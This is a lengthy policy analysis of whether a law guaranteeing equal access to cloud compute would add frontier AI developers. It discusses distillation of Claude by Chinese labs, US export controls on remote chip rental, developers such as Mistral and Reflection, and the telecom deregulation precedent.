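Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's outputs and train their own models on them. It attributes more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. MiniMax concentrated on programming and using software tools. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

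At this scale, distillation is cheap. If each of MiniMax's 13 million exchanges produced 10,000 tokens at $15 per million, the list price of Anthropic's mid-range model at the time, they would have cost about $2 million. Even if the cost of the prompts doubled that, the total would be about 3% of the $141 million MiniMax spent on research compute in a year.

The practice has since grown. Anthropic attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*. In September, the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI named six Chinese developers in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) and called distillation the core of their strategy.

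Sources disagree about how much these developers owe to distillation. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) quotes an American official who considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several, along with better engineering, algorithms and data. Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry describes distillation as a neutral and common technique.

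The agencies' advisory lists models that it says DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out later in 2025. The number of exchanges is a poor guide to results. In Anthropic's February count, Moonshot had over 20 times as many exchanges with Claude as DeepSeek did, yet by June its best model was less than two points ahead of DeepSeek's on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Those counts leave out exchanges with other leading developers' models and any campaigns that Anthropic missed. Distillation probably saved these developers considerable time and money, but the evidence doesn't show that they could not have built capable models without it.

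### If the leaders stop distillation

Anthropic's new defences mainly protect Claude's reasoning, the working it writes out before it answers. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) describes a test of how much that reasoning helps in training another model. A model trained on full records of Claude's reasoning scored 80.4% on a programming benchmark, while one trained on summaries scored 71.8%. The second model failed about 44% more tasks than the first, but it still solved most of the benchmark.

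Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that the company's defences have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99%. These defences include limits on editing past conversations, software that detects attempts to extract reasoning, and stricter usage limits for accounts that keep trying. Anthropic also gave up revenue from distillers' traffic, which came to trillions of tokens. Distillers can switch to a less protected model, so the defences will work much better if other leading AI companies adopt them.

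Distillation itself is not illegal, and the American government has mostly offered advice so far. Its security agencies recommended that developers share information and subtly alter their models' answers to suspected distillers. A bipartisan bill would add federal guidance (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a recommendation to impose costs on illicit extraction.

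There is already one sign of the effect on followers. Z.ai missed its planned November 2026 release of GLM-5.5, partly because of better safeguards against distillation, according to an anonymous source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). New American limits on renting chips abroad could delay the model further. But a model as large as GLM-5.5, with about 3 trillion parameters, could also be late for ordinary reasons, and Z.ai still released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, in November.

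Losing distillation could cancel much of what a second-tier developer gained from equal terms for compute. Suppose a developer spends $200 million a year on research compute and $1 million on distillation, which saves it from buying $30 million of expert examples and practice tasks. A 25% discount on compute would save it $50 million, but without distillation its data would cost $29 million more.

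Developers that already obey the leaders' terms of service would lose less. They can distil open-weight models whose licences allow it, as DeepSeek's licence for R1 does. But Chinese developers publish many of the best open-weight models, and if they fall further behind, everyone who distils their models will have weaker models to train from.

Distillation also does little to help a developer overtake a leader. AsiaOne notes that it can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced chips. A developer that catches up has no better model to copy, so it has to pay for its own experts and practice tasks, as the leaders do.

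## Which developers would gain, and would any reach the frontier?

Most small customers of cloud providers would pay less under an equal-access rule, while OpenAI and Anthropic might pay more. The rule alone probably has less than a 10% chance of bringing another developer to the frontier, although it could add one under generous assumptions.

The table assumes a rule like Ramzanali's sample bill, which bans volume discounts and free credits as well as favouritism. It covers American and allied developers.

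| Type of developer | Effect on the price it pays | What it mainly lacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier tenants (OpenAI, Anthropic) | Higher, unless long contracts keep their discount | More chips than anyone can yet supply |
| Well-funded new laboratories | Somewhat lower | Time, experienced staff and revenue |
| Second-tier developers that rent | Up to 40% lower | Money |
| Second-tier developers that own their chips | Almost none | Money |
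| Firms that adapt open-weight models | Lower, unless they rely on credits | A better model to start from |
| Academic groups | Lower, unless they rely on credits | Money |

### The largest and smallest customers

The frontier tenants' losses would depend on the uniform price. If it were 2% above what OpenAI pays now, as in the earlier example with two customers, OpenAI's $50 billion compute bill for 2026 would rise by $1 billion. If OpenAI instead lost a 25% discount from an unchanged list price, the bill would rise by almost $17 billion ($50 billion ÷ 0.75 ≈ $66.7 billion). The smaller figure is more realistic, because frontier tenants take so much capacity that a provider could not fill its data centres at the price small customers pay.

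Even a modest cost increase would fall on the wrong companies, because Google, Meta and SpaceXAI would pay hardly any of it. OpenAI and Anthropic could avoid some of the increase by leasing whole data centres or buying chips. In return for paying the rest, they would no longer have to worry about a provider giving its own AI lab priority over them.

Firms that adapt open-weight models would probably benefit most clearly. They buy compute in small amounts and on short contracts, so they pay close to the list price and are the first to go without in a shortage. Adapting a model on 256 GB300s for two weeks would cost about $580,000 at the July 2026 one-year price, and a 40% discount would save about $230,000. These firms can build good products, but the general ability of their models depends mostly on whoever trained the originals. They can't reach the frontier unless someone releases the weights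 of a frontier model.

An academic group with a $100,000 grant could rent about 20 of the same chips for a month, or 34 with the discount. The extra chips would allow more experiments, but the group still could not train anything close to a competitive general-purpose model. Many academic groups would also lose the free credits they now use. Governments' own computing programmes would help them more directly.

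### A new laboratory with plenty of compute

Reflection AI is a good test of whether well-funded newcomers can get compute under the present rules. Two former Google DeepMind researchers founded it in New York in March 2024. According to *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam* (Forlini, 2026), the company was valued at $25 billion by April 2026. In June it signed a $6.3 billion contract to use Nvidia GB300 chips in SpaceX's Colossus 2 data centre, and in July it added $1 billion of capacity from Nebius.

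Reflection signed both contracts during the worst of the shortage and before it had released a model. So a new company with enough money could find compute, even from a provider that trains competing models. Nvidia's investment in Reflection may have reassured suppliers, though. A newcomer with the same funds but no such backer might have had more trouble, and the rule could help such a company.

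Reflection's first model, Beam, came out in October 2026. In the company's own tests, it matched GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had already replaced. GLM-5.2 was about seven months behind the leader in mid-June, so matching it in October put Beam closer to eleven months behind. On DeepSWE, a test of long programming tasks, Beam scored 44% and Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 scored 61%. Reflection instead advertises how little text Beam generates to finish a task, which makes it cheaper to use.

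Beam is an impressive first model for Reflection, a company less than three years old. It came too soon after the SpaceX contract to have benefited much from the extra compute, so Reflection's next model will be a better test of what that compute can do. Meta, which has far more chips, released an open-weight model the day before Reflection published Beam's weights. Both models trailed the best Chinese ones on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work on a computer's command line (Marshall, 2026, *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*).

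### Mistral, Cohere and Character.AI

Mistral, a French developer, has kept up with the best open-weight models but not with the frontier. In October 2026 it previewed Large 4, trained from scratch on 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips in its own European data centres. Large 4 scored 62% on DeepSWE, one percentage point above GLM-5.3. Franzen (2026) cautions in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model* that the results differ on the public leaderboard, which uses each model's best configuration. In a blind comparison of programming work that Mistral ran with Surge AI, Large 4 scored 3.74 out of 5, ahead of three Chinese models but well behind Claude Opus 5 at 4.22. LeMagIT's *Open weight* (2026) also says that Large 4 can't rival Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and calls its running cost its biggest weakness.

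Training took about two months. At July 2026 rental prices for GB300s, that chip time would have cost between $22 million and $37 million. If final training runs took the same share of Mistral's research compute as they did at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai, all of its research compute would have cost roughly $100–390 million. Mistral is therefore a real example of the $200 million developer in the earlier calculations.

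An equal-access rule would do little for Mistral, because the company buys its own chips. In March 2026 it borrowed $830 million to pay for 13,800 GPUs, or about $60,000 each (Laurent, 2026, *Mistral réunit 722 millions d’euros pour financer l’achat de 13 800 GPU*). Mistral also sells computing capacity, so a European rule with no size threshold would cover it as a provider.

Money is a much bigger constraint. In September 2026 Mistral raised €3 billion, which Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* calls the largest equity round ever for a European technology company. At the March price, the full €3 billion would buy about 57,000 chips, whose combined power would be roughly an eighth of what Anthropic was using at the end of 2025.

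Cohere, a Canadian developer, has not been as close to the leader since April 2024, when its Command R+ ranked about level with the original GPT-4 on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from unnamed models. Cohere chose to make smaller models that companies can run on their own machines, and Command A, from March 2025, needs only two chips. In August 2025 it raised $500 million at a valuation of $6.8 billion. That sum would have paid OpenAI's 2025 cloud bill for about eleven days. Cheaper compute would have helped, but with that budget Cohere had good reason to avoid competing with OpenAI, whatever compute cost.

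Character.AI stopped training large models. Its founders had helped develop the technology behind modern language models at Google, and the company trained its own models for a popular service where people talk to fictional characters. In August 2024 Google hired the founders back and licensed the company's technology in a deal reportedly worth $2.7 billion. The remaining managers said training frontier models had become too expensive for a start-up. By 2025 Character.AI had about 20 million monthly users and was adapting open-weight models from Meta, DeepSeek and others.

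Equal terms would probably not have changed that decision. Character.AI had lost its best researchers and fallen behind in the race, and the rule would not stop a cloud provider from hiring a customer's founders. The rule would lower the company's costs now, since serving 20 million people takes a lot of inference.

### Why cheaper compute also helps the leaders

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of cheaper compute or better training methods. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can afford it. The performance effect is that every developer, including the leaders, can get better performance from a given budget.

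Image recognition shows how large the access effect can be. Training a system to classify a standard set of photographs with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. By then, the leading developers were building much more capable systems.

To see both effects together, suppose three developers spend $5 billion, $200 million and $2 million a year on compute, and each dollar buys four times as much effective compute as it did the year before. Effective compute counts better methods as well as better chips. Suppose also that a new capability would cost $10 billion to reach with today's chips and methods. The table shows what each developer's annual compute would cost at today's efficiency, with amounts large enough to reach the capability in bold.

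| Time | $5 billion a year | $200 million a year | $2 million a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Now | $5 billion | $200 million | $2 million |
| After 1 year | **$20 billion** | $800 million | $8 million |
| After 3 years | **$320 billion** | **$12.8 billion** | $128 million |
| After 7 years | **$82 trillion** | **$3.3 trillion** | **$33 billion** |

Everyone eventually gets the capability. But the largest developer always has 25 times as much effective compute as the second-largest, so it will usually reach the next capability first as well.

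Unlike a general fall in prices, an equal-access rule helps only the developers that now pay more. If the largest developer has a 40% discount, the second developer pays $200 million for compute that the largest could get for $120 million. At that price, the second developer would reach the capability after about 3.2 years. Equal terms would shorten this to about 2.8 years, a one-time narrowing of the gap.

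The example also assumes that every budget stays constant, which favors followers. Pilz and colleagues point out that leaders have increased their spending faster than others. They also find that leaders increasingly keep new training methods to themselves and sometimes design their own chips, so followers don't get the full benefit of each improvement.

The faster computing budgets grow, the less time the rule saves a follower. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year through 2025. If better methods multiplied its effective compute by another 2.8 each year, the total grew about 11-fold a year. Beam was about eleven months behind the leader. At that growth rate, a 40% discount, which buys 67% more compute, would move a follower only 2.5 months closer, and a 25% discount would move it 1.4 months closer.

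### Will the gap close by itself?

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) makes the best theoretical case that small budgets will eventually be enough. It argues that extra compute improves a model less and less, so the leaders' advantage will shrink even if their spending keeps growing exponentially. If so, advanced AI would spread without an equal-access rule.

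Their argument starts from a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text. A lower loss is better, but it can't fall to zero because no one can predict text perfectly. For effective compute *C*, measured in arithmetic operations, they use

loss = 1,070 × *C*^(−0.155) + 1.7.

The 1.7 is the part that more compute cannot remove. Gundlach and colleagues compare a follower that always spends $1,000 on training with a leader that starts at the same level and increases its spending by a factor of 3.57 each year. For both, chips become 1.4 times as cost-effective and methods 2.8 times as efficient each year. The table applies their formula.

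| Years after they spend the same | Leader's spending ÷ follower's | Follower's loss | Leader's loss | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 2.55 | 2.55 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 45 | 2.15 | 1.95 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 340,000 | 1.80 | 1.71 | 0.09 |
| 15 | 200 million | 1.74 | 1.70 | 0.03 |

The leader's advantage peaks after about 3.3 years and then shrinks, even though its lead in spending keeps growing. With an older estimate of how quickly compute reduces loss, the advantage peaks after nine or ten years.

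The result depends on several assumptions:

- Followers get every improvement in chips and methods as soon as leaders do.
- The same curve holds at much larger scales.
- Models learn to predict a fixed body of human text.
- A small difference in loss means a small difference in what models can do.

The third assumption has become much less realistic because leading developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, which can take a model beyond imitating people. Gundlach and colleagues are uncertain whether their result holds for such training. They also warn that a small difference in loss can matter a great deal when models compete directly. In their own data, models that are cheap to run had been catching up on a general-knowledge test, but a comparison by model size, their rough stand-in for training compute, was inconclusive and if anything suggested a constant or growing gap.

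Three of the same researchers and two colleagues later narrowed the claim in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026). They prove that followers always catch up on a measure with an upper limit, such as the percentage of test questions a model answers correctly. On a measure without a limit, followers catch up only if the score grows extremely slowly with compute. Otherwise the leader's advantage lasts or keeps growing.

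Suppose a task has many steps and a model fails if it gets any step wrong. The next table compares how two models do on a ten-step task, and the longest task each can finish in half of its attempts.

| | Error rate per step | Success on a 10-step task | Steps it can finish half the time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Follower, early | 1% | 90.4% | 69 |
| Leader, early | 0.5% | 95.1% | 139 |
| Follower, later | 0.1% | 99.0% | 693 |
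| Leader, later | 0.02% | 99.8% | 3,466 |

On the short task, the leader's advantage falls from 4.7 percentage points to 0.8. But the leader can at first handle tasks twice as long as the follower can, and later five times as long. A customer who wants help with short emails would soon stop noticing the difference, while one who wants an agent to run a month-long research project would notice it more.

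So far, the gap between the best open-weight and closed models has neither closed nor grown dramatically. In October 2025, Epoch AI put the average lag at three months, or 7 points on its capabilities index. For models since January 2026, it found an average of four months and 8 points. At the index's usual pace of 14 points a year, 8 points would be nearly seven months, so these lags are rough. In cybersecurity, the UK's AI Security Institute found a lag of four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of IKEA furniture assembly.

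These lags are much shorter than the difference in compute would suggest. A leader whose effective compute grows 11-fold a year would have had 1/25 of its current amount about 16 months ago and 1/150 about 25 months ago. Followers have presumably made up the difference by copying methods, distilling the leaders' models and raising their own budgets; equal terms for compute account for little of it.

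Gundlach and colleagues' model implies a growing lag rather than a steady one. In their model, a follower with a constant budget falls almost six months further behind each year, even as its loss approaches the leader's. Developers behind the frontier would not catch up, but the lag would matter less. For tasks that don't require the best model, that could disperse power more than a fourth or fifth frontier developer would.

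### How many frontier developers could the rule add?

The estimate below covers the first three years after a rule takes effect. It counts a developer as at the frontier if it is within three months of the leader, and it excludes developers that would have caught up without the rule. No one has measured most of its inputs, so the numbers are judgements.

| Assumption | Pessimistic | Middle | Optimistic |
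| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developers that rent compute and could plausibly compete | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Chance that unequal terms are what holds each one back | 5% | 15% | 40% |
| Chance that such a developer reaches the frontier once terms are equal | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| Chance that it adds to the total instead of replacing a leader | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| Expected number of frontier tenants lost to higher prices | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0 |
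| **Expected change in frontier developers** | **−0.05** | **+0.07** | **+1.3** |

The middle result is 4 × 0.15 × 0.2 × 0.75 − 0.02 = 0.07. With three developers at the frontier today, the expected number would rise to 3.07.

The pessimistic estimate includes only Reflection and Thinking Machines, which released its first model in July 2026. The middle estimate adds two others with similar funding. In the optimistic estimate, guaranteed supply persuades investors to fund several more. Meta and SpaceXAI don't count because they already have ample compute and own most of it.

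The middle estimate for the chance of being held back by unequal terms is only 15%, mainly because of Reflection's contracts. It is not even lower because other start-ups struggled to rent chips in early 2026. The 20% chance of then reaching the frontier may be too high. Even Meta, with far more compute than any of these companies, was still about six months behind the frontier a year after its hiring campaign. Equal terms would bring a follower at most two or three months closer, so it would have to close most of the gap in other ways.

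The estimated chance of a leader being replaced is based on Sutton's argument about competition on quality. The risk of losing a frontier developer that rents its compute is small because OpenAI and Anthropic have fast-growing revenue and could probably absorb a modest price rise.

Changing any one of the middle assumptions to its optimistic value still gives an estimate of less than a quarter of a developer. The estimate reaches one developer only if several of those assumptions are too pessimistic. That could happen if unequal terms are discouraging many more investors than the available evidence suggests.

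Other changes could easily have a bigger effect than the rule. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected how many notable models released in 2030 would use at least a tenth of the largest model's training compute. Its three scenarios gave 3, 11 and 56, a range that comes mostly from uncertainty about how many companies investors will fund at that scale. These figures count models rather than developers, and a tenth of the leader's compute may not be enough to reach the frontier.

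## Would foreign rivals gain most?

Chinese developers would probably gain more than anyone else from an equal-access rule that covered them, because they have experienced staff and good models but too few chips. But American export controls would keep most of them from using it. Developers in Europe, Canada and India could use it and would gain about as much as second-tier American developers.

### Short of chips

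The best Chinese developers were less than a year behind the frontier in mid-2026, despite having far less compute than the American leaders. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that all Chinese companies together owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that their share had been falling. That is about 1 million of the world's roughly 20 million H100-equivalents, or roughly what Meta's AI lab used.

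The 5% figure excludes smuggled chips and compute rented abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes both and estimates China's total at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. The central estimate is slightly less than OpenAI and Anthropic used combined, and all of China's AI companies have to share it.

Chinese chip makers can't fill the gap soon. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* projects that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips. Garcia Herrero's *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (2026) puts the performance of two leading Chinese chips 55 to 75% below that of the H100, which Nvidia introduced in 2022.

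Some Chinese developers are also short of money. Z.ai's $216 million a year for research compute would not have bought a frontier developer's chips under any rule. But ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, can raise very large sums. Fifteen Chinese banks pledged $18.9 billion towards a loan reportedly meant for its data centres in Southeast Asia. According to Garcia Herrero, that was 64% of the loan, which implies a total of about $29.5 billion. ByteDance is more plausibly held back by a lack of permission to use the best chips than by a lack of money.

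Black-market prices support this. *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026) reports that a server with Nvidia's B300 chips costs up to $3.4 million in Shenzhen. If it holds the usual eight chips, each costs up to $425,000, about seven times what Mistral paid per GPU. Part of the difference compensates sellers for breaking the law, but buyers would not pay it if they could easily get enough chips another way.

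More compute would help Chinese developers even if scarcity has taught them to manage without it. An expert quoted by DW said the American restrictions had forced them to be "more creative and efficient." If so, they would also get more out of any additional chips.

### Renting abroad

The United States bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, but for years Chinese companies could rent the same chips elsewhere. A cloud company based in Singapore might buy Nvidia chips and install them in Malaysia. A developer in Beijing could then train a model on them over the internet, and the chips would never enter China. The Next Web's *The US is mapping how China rents the Nvidia chips* called this arrangement "perfectly legal" in August 2026. Data Center Dynamics describes an earlier report that ByteDance was even renting Nvidia's best chips inside the United States, from Oracle.

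Garcia Herrero cites Institute for Progress estimates that compute rented abroad made up 23% of China's total in 2026 and could have reached 32% in 2027. About two-thirds of the demand was for data centres in Southeast Asia. She estimates that 32% of the working data-centre capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia had known Chinese owners or tenants. If every unidentified tenant were Chinese, the share would be 63%.

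American officials may have left this route open on purpose. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests that doing so let the government monitor Chinese companies, kept customers for American cloud services and gave Washington access it could threaten to withdraw.

### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, restricted this trade on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out the main terms:

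- A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if it knows that the data centre will provide "significant" compute to a company based in China, or to one whose ultimate parent is based there. The same applies to Macau and other countries under an American arms embargo.
- Compute is significant above 12 million units of "total processing performance". An H100 has about 15,800 units, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. Data centres that work together as one system count together.
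- A data centre that takes on such customers later also needs a licence. Those already serving them have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get one.
- Shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil need a licence whoever the final customer is, unless the recipient is an American company or its subsidiary and the supplier files reports.

The threshold is low for a developer that trains large models. Renting 760 H100s would cost about $18 million a year at October's price of $2.74 an hour per chip. To get 100,000 of them without a licence, a Chinese developer would have to spread them over more than 130 unconnected sites. It could serve users from those sites, but it couldn't train a large model across them.

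The rule still allows some access. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) commits the Bureau to considering each licence application separately. It also exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose videos for social media users. This exemption could be hard to police, because a company can use many of the same chips to train a language model.

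The early effects were as expected. Data centres in Asia began offering buyers in the United States and Western Europe capacity that had been meant for Chinese customers. Stan reports that the rental price of a B300 fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in late November. When the number of chips is fixed, keeping Chinese developers out makes compute cheaper for everyone else. An equal-access rule that let them in would raise prices for everyone else, including the Western start-ups it was meant to help.

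### What losing access would cost

Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas compute, people familiar with the matter told The Business Times.

How much this would set Moonshot back depends on what each release contained. If each new model were still as close to the frontier on its release day as before, the main effect would be a longer wait for users. Moonshot's newest model would be six months old on average instead of three. If each release brought only the same improvement as before, Moonshot would progress at half its former speed. A developer that had been keeping pace with the frontier would then fall about six months further behind each year.

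The forecast also implies that Moonshot depends heavily on rented chips. If each release takes a fixed amount of compute, the interval between releases would double only if Moonshot lost half of its compute. Losing 23%, the estimate for China as a whole, would lengthen the interval from 6 months to only 7.8 (6 ÷ 0.77). Moonshot may rent much more than other Chinese companies, or the chips it rents may be much better for training than those it has at home.

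Nobody has published the reasoning behind the forecast, so outsiders can't check it. The sources may have wanted to persuade Washington to relax the rule or to prepare investors for delays. Leading American developers were also making distillation harder, so a slowdown in Moonshot's releases in 2027 wouldn't prove that a lack of chips was the cause. Moonshot may still have some access to chips, since BIS could grant some licences and now lets some of Nvidia's older H200 chips into China under conditions.

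Moonshot's forecast, even if accurate, is about losing compute altogether, while an equal-access rule would mostly change its price. Suppose a Chinese developer rents 23% of its compute and a rule cuts the rent by 25%. The same money would buy a third more rented compute, raising the developer's total by about 8%. The forecast is better evidence of how much being allowed to rent matters, and an equal-access rule would not override export controls.

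### A duty to serve and a duty to refuse

An equal-access rule covers only lawful customers, so a provider could refuse a Chinese developer if serving it required a licence that nobody had obtained. This would exclude most large Chinese customers of data centres abroad.

Foreign rivals might be able to use data centres in the United States. The November rule restricts chips sent to data centres overseas. As the Carnegie Endowment explained in May 2026, BIS has limited power over compute inside the country, because selling to a company that operates there is not an export, even if its parent is foreign. An American subsidiary of a Chinese developer could therefore lawfully buy compute from a data centre in Virginia.

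At present, a cloud provider can refuse to serve a Chinese-owned company in America. Under Ramzanali's sample bill, the company might sue for damages, and the provider would have to persuade a court that it is not "similarly situated" to an American one. Without an explicit exclusion, an equal-access law could give Chinese developers a right to compute in America just after export controls took away their access in Malaysia.

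Congress could remove the problem by extending export controls to remote use of chips. The House has passed a bill to do this, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026).

Ramzanali's blueprint includes security measures, and he says a more competitive cloud market would help the United States in its rivalry with China. The blueprint would require cloud providers to verify their customers' identities, a policy that both the Trump and Biden administrations have proposed (as the newsletter post *Weekly* notes). It would also restrict foreign adversaries' ownership and control of American cloud providers. That restriction wouldn't stop DeepSeek from renting chips, because it applies to owners and not customers. With identity checks, a provider would know that DeepSeek was the customer, but another law would have to determine whether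 the provider must refuse it.

A provider could also break export law by serving a barred customer, or owe damages for refusing a lawful one. Lawmakers could protect providers that refuse in good faith, but a broad protection would give providers an excuse to turn away competitors. Amazon, for instance, might cite a Chinese investor as its reason for rejecting a promising start-up. It would be safer to let providers refer doubtful cases to a regulator that had to decide within a few days.

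A European rule would conflict more sharply with American export law. Moonshot has reportedly looked for capacity in European data centres, mainly for inference (Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*). If European law required providers to serve Moonshot, those that obeyed could lose their supply of American chips. The EU could avoid this by letting providers refuse anyone American export law excludes, but Washington would then decide who could use compute in Europe.

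### Ways around the exclusion

Chinese developers might still benefit through resellers, which rent chips from a hyperscaler and rent them out again. An equal-access rule would help resellers, because a hyperscaler could no longer refuse them or charge them more. The hyperscaler would check a reseller's identity but might know little about the reseller's customers.

The November rule covers indirect supply. To enforce such a ban, an equal-access law could require resellers to give BIS a list of the remote users they intend to serve in China and certain other countries. Companies that want to export H200 chips to China must already do this, according to *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. Some resellers would lie about whom they serve. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion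 of exports to China, a gap that Epoch AI considers consistent with large-scale smuggling. But hiding tens of thousands of connected chips that one customer uses for months is harder than hiding a few hundred, so resellers would probably help Chinese developers more with inference than with frontier training.

Chinese companies are less able to get chips through foreign subsidiaries, because the November rule applies to any company whose ultimate parent is Chinese. But their subsidiaries can still get access to American models. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms* that OpenAI and Google confirmed they supply advanced AI to the Singapore units of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. Those units can use the finished models, but this doesn't give them chips to train their own.

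Published models are the hardest route to close. An American start-up can download a model from Alibaba or Moonshot and run it in Amazon's cloud without the Chinese developer renting any chips. *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Bresnick, 2026) argues that American chips and clouds are helping Chinese models to spread. An equal-access rule would help them spread further by making them cheaper for small companies to run. The White House seems unlikely to ban the practice soon. In July 2026 it backed open-weight models while accusing Moonshot of copying Anthropic's models (Axios, *White House draws new AI line on China*, 2026).

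A Chinese developer gains influence and reputation when more people use its models, but often little money, because anyone can run a free model on rented chips without paying the company that trained it. An equal-access rule with a firm exclusion would therefore do more to spread Chinese models than to help Chinese developers build better ones.

### Developers in other countries

Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada can rent or buy American chips without these obstacles, so they would pay less for whatever they rent, just as a similar American company would.

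Gulf developers have money but less secure access to chips. The November rule restores an older licence requirement for several groups of countries (Morrison Foerster). One of those groups includes the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. A right to rent chips in American data centres could therefore be worth more to a developer in Abu Dhabi than to Mistral.

But the Gulf's experience also shows that access to compute is not enough to reach the frontier. In 2023 the Technology Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory in Abu Dhabi, trained Falcon 180B, then the largest open-weight language model, on up to 4,096 chips in Amazon's cloud. Three years later, no Gulf developer was close to the frontier. The institute could rent a large cluster from an American provider, so something else must have held it back, probably a shortage of experienced researchers or a smaller long-term budget.

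For companies in India, protection against losing service may matter more than price. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended email and other services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the EU imposed sanctions on it. Neither Indian nor American law required the suspension. Microsoft restored the services within days, after Nayara went to court in Delhi. An equal-access rule might have prevented the suspension, but only if it specified which country's laws determined whether a customer was lawful. An American or European rule wouldn't oblige anyone to build data centres in India. Governments that want compute in their own countries would have to attract providers or pay for it themselves.

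### Dispersal among whom?

Whether gains for foreign developers count as a benefit depends on what supporters of the rule want to disperse. Suppose a new developer with 1 million H100-equivalents joins the five large American ones. The table shows how the new developer's nationality changes the effective number under three definitions. For simplicity, it leaves out existing foreign developers.

| Home of the new developer | American developers | Countries | Democracies |
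| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 5.44 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| France | 4.51 | 1.32 | 1.32 |
| China | 4.51 | 1.32 | 1.00 |

People who want power spread among American companies can point out that antitrust law exists to protect customers and citizens at home. American courts and regulators can hold these companies to the same rules, and more competition among them doesn't strengthen a military rival. But one government has authority over all of them. It could pressure five companies almost as easily as three, and users abroad would still depend on American decisions.

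People who want power spread among countries care most about dependence on one country's AI models. A business in Jakarta that can choose between American and Chinese models is less exposed if either government cuts it off. Choyleva (2026), in *China is betting on spreading AI*, suggests that China's wide use of AI may matter more to Asia than who has the smartest model. On this view, an equal-access rule that excludes Chinese developers protects a large concentration of power. The main objection is that stronger Chinese developers could also strengthen the Chinese state, including its armed forces and its surveillance of its own citizens.

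Spreading power among democracies is meant to avoid both problems. Developers in France, Canada or Japan could give users an alternative to American companies, and their governments answer to voters and courts. But deciding which countries belong is difficult. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 had a list of favoured places, reproduced by JD Supra, that included Canada, France and Germany but not India, the world's largest democracy. The government never enforced the rule and has now repealed it. A new list would require the same choice about whom to include, and Washington would make the final decision as long as allied developers rely on American chips.

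## Did opening other networks by law bring in lasting competitors?

Access laws brought many lasting competitors into American electricity generation but few into local telephone service. Most telephone entrants rented the old monopoly's network, and few later built their own. Nobody has yet tried an equal-access rule for compute, so these cases are the best available check on the estimate that such a rule would add only 0.07 frontier developers. On most points, AI development looks more like local telephone service than electricity generation.

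### Renting the telephone network

Before 1996, most American households could buy local telephone service from only one company. The Telecommunications Act of that year let competitors enter the market by building their own networks, reselling the service of the incumbent (the company that already owned the local network), or leasing parts of the incumbent's network.

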